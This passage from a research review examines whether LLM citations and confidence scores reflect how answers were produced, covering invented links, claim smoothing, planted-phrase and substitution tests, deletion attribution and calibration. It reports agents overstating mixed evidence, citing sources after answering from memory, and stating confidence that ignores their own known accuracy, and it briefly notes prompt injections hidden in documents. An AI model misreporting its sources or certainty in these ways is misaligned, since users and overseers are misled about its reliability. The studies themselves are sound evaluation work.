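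### Invented references and real papers that do not fit

The best-known citation failure is the reference that does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten systems. Between 5% and 18% of them did not work, depending on the system. The researchers then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If it had none, they classed the address as invented, which was the case for 3% to 13% of all addresses. (The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages.)

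Deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that did a single search. Most of the difference came from Google's agent, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. In a larger set of questions across 32 fields, 5.4% of addresses failed in business and 11.4% in theology. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the addresses cited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

This failure is easy to repair because a program can test a link. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model also called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. Amani and colleagues, using the same categories, found only 1% to 2% invented addresses in their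 data.

A link checker can't detect when a real source fails to support a claim. Jeong audited 4,863 citations that three models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, produced while researching open biomedical questions. Only 0.7% of the identifiers were invented. The two judges' figures of 15.9% and 10.6% cover only citations to papers that exist. In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the identifier led to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

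The 15.9% includes only citations that gave no support. The same judge rated 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting the answer and 46.7% as partially supporting it. It read only titles and abstracts, which may explain some of the partial ratings. But a recheck of 149 citations against the full text found that 16.1% gave no support, which is nearly the same rate.

Newer models often cite a relevant source but overstate what it shows. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing because the report turns mixed evidence into a firm conclusion. They extracted the main conclusions from research reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful)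 to 5, and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading.

Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions reached that level for two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. The range was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags in a sample.

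Part of the reason is that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was typically a snippet of about 585 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents alone or the instructions alone helped much less.

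### Supported claims that are still wrong

The insurer's answer is wrong but would pass every check described so far. Wording the claim more strictly, as "a customer who files today has 60 days", could expose the error, because the 2023 policy supports that claim only if the policy is still in force. But a checker would need to see the policy's dates, and the assistant received only section 7. If the dates are on the cover page, no checker that reads only the passage can find the problem. The insurer would have to store each document's period of validity with every passage taken from it, and compare that period with the date of the question.

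A source can also be unreliable itself. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the credibility of the sources separately from whether the answers followed them. An assistant that accurately repeated an unreliable website would score well on support but poorly on credibility. They used 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

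A cited passage may be accurate but about something else. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied medical systems that answer a question about one drug with trial results for another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and the answer says "the response rate was 40%" and cites a real trial of drug Y. A checker that tests only that sentence will find 40% in the source and pass it. The checker has to add the name of drug X to the sentence before testing it, and the sentence would then fail because the trial was of drug Y.

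In tests of 13 models under the most adverse conditions, Caruzzo and colleagues found this error in 8% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Models with special medical training were no safer, and some reached 86.7%. In a system already in use, the rate was 7.8% over 740 drug-disease pairs, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

Removing the misleading trial evidence from the retrieved documents eliminated the error, but the models then made things up. Adding a check that the evidence concerns the drug in the question worked much better. It caught 98.7% of the cases, and 97% of its alarms were correct. A similar check would suit an insurer whose document store covers several products, since a passage about travel insurance could easily be used to support an answer about home insurance.

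Checking claims one at a time doesn't catch what an answer leaves out. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* argues that medical answers can be literally accurate to their sources and still mislead patients, who may form a very different impression than they would from reading the sources themselves. The paper bases this on searches about topics such as disputed diagnoses and the safety of procedures.

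### What citations do to readers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links increased people's trust in AI search answers and their willingness to share them, and that it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Their preregistered experiment compared answers with and without links, using 4,927 participants representative of US adults. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, including one on inflation, but not for those on vaccines or gun control.

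In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask their own questions, which ChatGPT answered. The researchers added zero, one or five citations to each answer. These were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. This differs from Li and Aral's result, perhaps because participants could see a link's address by hovering over it and could easily recognise an address from someone else's question as wrong.

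Participants in two user studies rarely checked citations. Ding and colleagues found that participants checked a citation for only 9.77% of the answers that had one. In another user study of chat assistants, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users were the most active, but even they pointed at references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was still high, even for systems with less accurate references.

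Outside the laboratory, the rate can be far lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, on 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. Employees may be more careful with a tool they use for work. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports a company survey in which 48% said they sometimes or often clicked the sources in an internal assistant, though they may overstate how often they check.

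Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. The experiment cannot show whether the sources lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

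## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

Passage 2 supports the answer "60 days", and the trace shows that the model received it. But the assistant might have answered "60 days" anyway, from deadlines it had seen in training, and attached the citation afterwards. The insurer needs to know which happened because the fix depends on it. If passage 2 produced the answer, removing the old policy from the document store should correct it. If the answer came from training, the assistant may keep answering "60 days" and cite another page.

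Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. These conditions are presence, support and contribution, applied to a single citation.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document, but post-rationalised, though still correct, if the model answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. A model that only matches words might even cite a document about Berlin's night-life, and that citation would be wrong as well as post-rationalised. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from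 memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as its source.

The faithful citation and the correct but post-rationalised one look identical on the page, so a test has to change what the model receives.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. From each answer they took a phrase that carried a citation, typically about four tokens long, and pasted it into a document that did not contain the fact. Then they asked the question again.

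When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model correctly named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now cited the Nixon passage too.

| Where the phrase went | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, answers that cited the altered document for it |
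|---|---|---|
| A random document from another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The experiment shows that the model can cite a document because it contains matching words, even when the document does not support the answer. The 57% is a share of altered documents that were chosen because they were on topic. It does not show how many of the citations users normally see are post-rationalised, although the paper's abstract can give that impression. The test also does not show where the answer came from. The model may have read "Carl Weathers" in one of the two original passages, which it still cited, and added a citation to the Nixon passage because it contained the name.

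The researchers also checked whether the altered documents contained enough to produce the answer. Given only the altered document, Command-R+ repeated the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents were therefore poor sources, as intended. But the rate for the originally cited documents is surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's wording changes easily when the context changes.

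Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control run without the planted words. Their prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered document could be cited only in place of the original one. The citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Getting a model to add a citation is probably easier than getting it to move one, which may explain some of the gap from 57%, though the models and the choice of documents also differed.

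The control was needed when the researchers planted the words in a document that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the effect was 11% to 20%. Counting every citation to that document gave 79% to 90%, which overstated post-rationalisation. That figure was 100% without any planted words, because the researchers had selected documents the model already cited.

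They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers regardless of which passage the agent cited. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of all these results. Once someone has pasted the words into a document, the document contains them, so a model told to answer from its passages could legitimately cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

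### Deleting passages

A more direct test of contribution is to delete a passage and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. The investigator runs the model on the recorded answer, with and without the passage, and reads off the probability it assigns to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, usually expressed as a logarithm, where 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean less probable answers. The test avoids the randomness of sampling because it doesn't generate a new answer, but it requires token probabilities, which a model provider may not offer.

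In the simplest version, leave-one-out, the investigator deletes each source in turn and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability drops. A context of 98 sentences takes 98 extra runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with approximations, for example by using a smaller model to discard most of the sources first.

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead deletes many sentences at once. In every run, it keeps each sentence with probability one half and records the probability p that the language model generates the original answer. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The fit uses LASSO, which favours giving most sentences a weight of zero. Each sentence's weight is its score.

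This works with few runs because an answer usually depends on few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, 32 runs were enough to show that two of the 98 sentences in the context were mainly responsible for an answer about the weather in Antarctica. Across three sets of tasks and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. It also placed prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, at the top of the list more than 95% of the time.

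Deletion can also mislead in ordinary text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may appear to have no source, because the model can still work out the age from the first sentence of the answer after the source is deleted. If the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the investigator has changed one fact as well as removing another.

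The problem of facts the model already knows is harder to avoid. Trinh and colleagues trained models further on a set of documents and compared how deletion-based methods ranked the same passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They also adapted four methods to separate passages whose content the model had learned from passages that were new to it, but none could do so reliably.

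Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved documents, and select the tokens whose predictions change most. They then use gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the words in the documents that caused the change. Their method agreed with human annotators in about 79% to 87% of cases, depending on the settings. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so this agreement is evidence that the citations are plausible, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful to how the model produced the answer.

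### When two passages contain the same fact

Suppose the insurer's store had held two copies of the old policy, perhaps as a PDF and a web page, and the search had returned both. Deleting passages might then give these invented results:

| Copies left in the context | Log-probability of "60 days" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.10 | 90% |
| One | −0.12 | 89% |
| Neither | −2.30 | 10% |

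Leave-one-out gives each copy a score of only 0.02, but deleting both lowers the log-probability by 2.20. An investigator who tried only single deletions would wrongly conclude that the old policy had nothing to do with the answer.

Random deletions work better, because a quarter of the runs lack both copies. A simple linear fit to these log-probabilities would give each copy a weight of 1.10, half the joint effect. That identifies both copies, although it wrongly predicts that deleting only one would make a large difference. With five copies, only one run in 32 would be expected to lack them all, and a set of 32 runs would have about a 36% chance of including no such run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest keeping a few deletions out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their effects.

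Documents often state the same fact in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In its main sample, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside its officially marked location. In a slightly larger sample, this was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. Retrieval systems also create copies when they split documents into overlapping passages.

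Yuan and colleagues then hid the marked location from four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model from OpenAI. They used questions that the model had answered correctly and for which another copy of the fact remained visible. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of its 32 questions correctly, but only 53% when every known copy was hidden. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden and became wrong when every known copy was hidden. Hiding only the marked location would have missed that these answers depended on the document.

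Even the second test shows only that the answer depended on the fact. If two passages contain the fact, deleting them in any combination cannot show which one the model used. This may not matter when both passages are equally reliable, but it does when one is the official policy and the other is an old blog post.

Copies also cause problems for other scoring methods. A model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, are sometimes used to measure contribution because they take little compute. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that attention split the credit between overlapping passages. In its removal test, deleting the passages with the highest attention scores damaged the answer less than deleting those with the lowest. The paper's alternative, RISE, shifts credit from redundant copies to passages with unique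 information. This gives a reader a short list of distinct evidence, but makes RISE unsuitable for an insurer that has to find every copy of a superseded policy.

### Changing the fact instead of removing it

Counterfactual value substitution leaves the passages in place and changes the fact in them. The investigator changes the deadline in the insurer's stored context from 60 to 75 days wherever it appears, then runs the model again. If the answer is "75 days", the model used the passages. If it is still "60 days", the model answered from memory. An answer with neither number, or with both, is usually inconclusive.

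Suppose 38 of 40 unaltered replays gave "60 days", and 37 of 40 gave "75 days" after the investigator changed the deadline in passage 2 to 75 days. Since only passage 2 contains a filing deadline, the insurer can be confident that it determined the answer. If there were two copies of the deadline, the investigator could change one to 75 and the other to 70. This might show which copy the model tends to use, but it would also make the copies disagree, which they did not in the original run.

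Deleting the cited passage and replacing it with an altered version can give opposite results for the same answer, because they test different kinds of causal effect. A model that can produce the answer without the passage may still follow the passage when it is present, so altering the passage changes the answer but deleting it does not.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models on 800 factual questions, using answers that contained a number also found in the retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims. When the researchers changed the number in the passages, the model's answer changed to match in 191 of the 220, which suggests that the passages usually determined its answer even when it could have answered without them.

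| Model | Claims with a clear result | Drawn from memory | Memory claims that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions. Within the Qwen family, the share drawn from memory rose with size, though the evidence comes mostly from the difference between the smallest and largest models. Model family also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B drew on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. All but the two smallest models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers could learn almost nothing from a citation about where a number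 came from.

When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that the film came out in 1977, but it cited three passages that had been edited to date the film to 1952. In another case, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated this with two citations. The iPhone date is wrong, but its citations are faithful because the model took the date from the passages it cited.

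### How far to trust the rates

These percentages depend heavily on the size of the edit. When Abbas and colleagues shifted a year by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims. The rate was 8.2% with their standard edit of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% with an edit of 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the larger edits partly measure how well a model rejects implausible dates. The smallest edit is closest to ordinary use, where a wrong document is usually wrong by a plausible amount.

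Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

Larger models may also detect the false values used in the test. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer repeated the false value from the passages but also gave the true one and disputed the source. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the answer repeated the date but added that it could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as drawn from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three human annotators checked 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic labels in 83% of cases. Most of the disagreements involved answers that followed the passage while disputing it.

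A simpler mistake had roughly doubled some of the original results. The researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. In one passage, they changed the year to 2029 in the body but left the heading "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that took the year from the heading appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. An investigator who edits the insurer's policy would also have to check headings, file names and summaries for the deadline.

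These rates are far below the 57% for Command-R+, mainly because the two experiments measure different things. Wallat and colleagues measured how often a model cites a document because a phrase was pasted into it, and the 57% comes from documents that were already on topic. Abbas and colleagues measured how often the answer itself ignores a change in the passages. A model can take its answer from the right passage and still cite another one because of a pasted phrase, which only the first experiment would count. Abbas and colleagues also give the leak through titles as a reason for the difference. That leak helps explain high rates in substitution tests, including their own earlier ones, but it can't explain the 57%, because Wallat and colleagues didn't substitute any values. The models also differed in size, with Command-R+ having about seven times as many parameters as the largest of the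 six.

### Can a check of support detect memory?

Substitution requires a new answer for every claim, so a detector that needs less computation would be useful for monitoring thousands of answers. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random claim drawn from memory than to a random claim drawn from the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

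The researchers first tried an entailment checker, which scores how well a passage supports a claim. It averaged 0.51 across the six models, no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better. The researchers conclude that the failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check.

Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, because the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage, so no passage could agree with the model's memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the claimed number appeared in the cited passages for none of the 35 memory claims, but for 96.5% of the cited claims drawn from the passages. A program that only searched the cited passages for the number would have scored about 0.98. The entailment checker had the same text, yet it gave the memory claims a higher average support score,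 0.33 against 0.21.

A weak checker seems to have overlooked a visible contradiction. All four checkers were small specialised classifiers, and the researchers did not try a large language model as the judge. What the checkers had learned in training may also have influenced them. The claims from memory were often true, while those drawn from the edited passages included statements such as that the iPhone was released in 1967, which a classifier might mark down as implausible whatever the passage said.

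The structural argument still holds for ordinary, unedited passages. If a passage contains the same fact that the model remembers, no checker given only the claim and the passage can determine whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. Better checkers should detect the cases created in this experiment, where memory and passage disagree and the citation therefore doesn't support the claim. But they would still miss the correct, post-rationalised citations that the argument is about.

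### A detector based on what the model already knows

The most successful detectors compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the token where the disputed number appears. One of them uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. If the model hasn't memorized the year, its entropy is high without the passages and falls sharply with them, but if it has, the entropy is low both times. A small change suggests that the answer came from memory.

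This contrast averaged an AUROC of about 0.79. Similar comparisons over a whole sentence scored 0.67 to 0.70, because a dozen other tokens obscure the one informative token. Leave-one-out averaged 0.61. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. It was not designed for this purpose, and a source's contribution to an answer's probability is evidently a poor guide to whether the answer came from memory.

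Even a score of 0.79 overstates how well the detector would work in practice, because the researchers knew which number they had changed, while an operator would have to check every number in an answer. Checking every number lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67. A more serious problem is that the detector measures what the model has learned, not what it used to produce the answer. Among the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have produced unaided, the score was only 0.65.

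Whether such a detector is worth using depends on its precision, here the share of its flags that are right (and not the citation precision of the previous section). Let a correct flag be worth c times as much as a false flag costs. With precision P, the average gain per flag is

P · c − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

which is positive only if P exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors matter equally, c is 1 and more than half the flags have to be right. If missing a memory claim is three times as bad as a false alarm, more than a quarter have to be right.

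Few claims come from memory, which makes it difficult to detect them with high precision. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, and a detector flags 100 claims, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is nearly four times that of random flagging, but if a false alarm is as bad as a missed memory claim, the 70 false alarms outweigh the 30 correct flags. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the correct flags count for 90 and outweigh the false alarms.

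In the tests, the detector's precision never rose above 0.45, so flagging made things worse for all six models when a false alarm counted as much as a missed case. When a missed case counted three times as much, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. An operator who considers a false alarm a minor nuisance might accept the detector for a model like Qwen2.5-14B. A single disputed answer doesn't need a detector, because the substitution test itself takes only a few more replays.

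### What happens inside a model when it cites

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model rather than only testing inputs and outputs. They studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B determines whether it adds a citation to a simple answer, such as the capital of Uganda.

The researchers ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. They then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's intermediate numbers (activations) from one run into the other at a chosen place. If this makes the model more likely to write an opening bracket, which begins a citation, instead of a full stop, that place affects whether the model cites.

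Many parts of the network contributed to the decision, and no single component controlled it. Disturbing one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it.

The evidence for a shallow process comes mainly from the name in the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects how the model represents the name when it appears again in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet replacing the activations at that one word in the question was enough to restore or suppress the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one mentioned in the document, and later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites it. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, though one might expect them to be if the model cited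 the document because it had taken the answer from it.

The components they found do affect citing. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, with little effect on the answers. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%, so nearly all answers still had citation errors.

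These findings fit the planting experiments, in which a few matching words could attract a citation. But they come from one model with 8 billion parameters and from simple facts in a single document. The unrelated documents contained random facts, so the main comparison lacked the most informative case, a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model had cited that too, the evidence for shallow matching would be much stronger. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they cannot say how far answering and citing rely on the same mechanisms, or whether any particular answer came from the document.

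One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for a faithful citation is that altering the relevant information in the document should change the answer or the way the model reaches it. They left this untested because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internals. Substitution can test whether the answer changes without that understanding, by changing every copy of a number and reading the new answer.

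None of these studies measured citation faithfulness in a frontier model. Yuan and colleagues included GPT-6.1 Sol, but only to test whether its answers depended on a fact in the document. Abbas and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters because their detectors need token probabilities, which the companies behind closed models do not provide. The substitution test requires only changing a number in a passage in the model's context and asking again, so it could be run on a frontier model today. The rise with model size in the Qwen family gives some reason to expect frontier models to answer from memory more often. But a stronger model may also be better at spotting the altered number, which would make the test a poor guide to how it treats an ordinary document.

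## What a confidence score says about an output

The insurer's second system, the claims sorter, cites no passages. It marked the customer's claim as late with a confidence score of 0.93. The score doesn't explain the label, since it doesn't point to a date, a policy or a past claim. The insurer can use it only to judge how far to rely on the label, and for that it has to know how often labels with such scores are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish calibration, which helps people decide when to believe an output, from evidence such as the influential training examples, which helps explain why they should believe it.

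### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of label i, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose the sorter computed 1.8 for "late" and −0.8 for "on time". Their exponentials are 6.05 and 0.45, so "late" gets 6.05/6.50, or 0.93.

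The results look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the labels are right. It also divides all the probability among the available labels. If a customer uploaded a recipe by mistake, the sorter would still split the probability between "late" and "on time", possibly giving one of them a high score.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the outputs to which it gives confidence p are right. Calibration describes a set of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong. Calibrated scores can still be useless for finding errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same score to right and wrong outputs.

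Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Take 100 invented predictions in two bins:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
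|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second. If the analyst had put all 100 predictions into one bin, the two gaps would have partly cancelled. Mean confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.78, for an error of 0.07. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins.

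The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. If every prediction above had exactly the mean confidence of its bin, the Brier score would be 0.186. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.70 with 0.75 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only to 0.171. Giving all 100 predictions the same confidence of 0.78 would do almost as well, at 0.172.

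This is because these scores barely separate right predictions from wrong ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a random right prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, is only about 0.53. Recalibrating the scores cannot add information they lack.

### Repairing the numbers

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The developer divides all the logits by a number T before applying softmax, and picks the T that gives the best calibration on labelled cases the model did not train on. (The temperature setting for sampling text works by the same division.) For two labels whose logits differ by d, the formula becomes

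p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

The sorter's d is 2.6. With T = 2, its score of 0.93 falls to 0.79.

For any positive T, a larger d still gives a larger p. The ranking of claims therefore stays the same, as does the AUROC, and a label that was above 0.5 stays above it. With three or more labels, each case keeps its top label, but the ranking of cases by confidence can change.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) identifies a case in which temperature scaling cannot correct a model's confidence scores. The method never moves a score across 0.5, so it fails when a model's confidence is always above 0.5 but its accuracy is below 0.5. Shen tested 11 small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the method failed for this reason in 8 of the 22 combinations.

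One of them was Gemma3-1B, which answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the scores up or down, reduced it to 0.030. But the AUROC was 0.516, so an operator could learn from the recalibrated scores that the model was usually wrong, and almost nothing about which answers were right.

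### Confidence in a language model's answer

Operators can measure a language model's confidence in several ways, which may disagree:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the text it wrote, found by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens.
- Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%".

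Token probabilities measure how likely the assistant is to produce a particular wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Several wordings can express one claim. If the assistant would write "60 days" with probability 0.5, "sixty days" with 0.3 and "within 60 days" with 0.1, the meaning has a probability of 0.9, but no single wording has more than 0.5. The probability of a wording also falls with its length. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.36, whether or not it is true. Analysts often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but the result is no longer the probability of anything in particular.

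A more basic difficulty is that token probabilities measure how likely text is to follow what came before it. With the superseded policy in the context, "60 days" is a very likely continuation but a false answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, make the same point about reasoning, where a final answer can be highly probable given steps that contain a mistake. In their tests of five small open models on mathematical questions, averaging token probabilities over the whole reasoning text gave a lower calibration error than using only the final answer's tokens, though in some cases the difference was within the margin of error.

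Measuring agreement avoids the problem of wording if the analyst groups the sampled answers by meaning. A common measure, semantic entropy, is low when most samples fall into one group and high when they are spread over many. It can reveal errors that vary from run to run, but it misses errors that repeat. If 38 of the insurer's 40 replays give the same wrong answer, "60 days", agreement is still 0.95.

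Stated confidence takes only one run and needs no access to token probabilities, so it suits closed models, but models tend to give high numbers whatever the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most of the wrong answers also had high confidence. When the researchers trained one of the models with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, meaning that its stated confidence matched its average accuracy more closely but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

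Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict something from a model's activations. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and for one model its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they coincided and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04. The models contained usable information about their own accuracy, but their stated confidence hardly reflected it.

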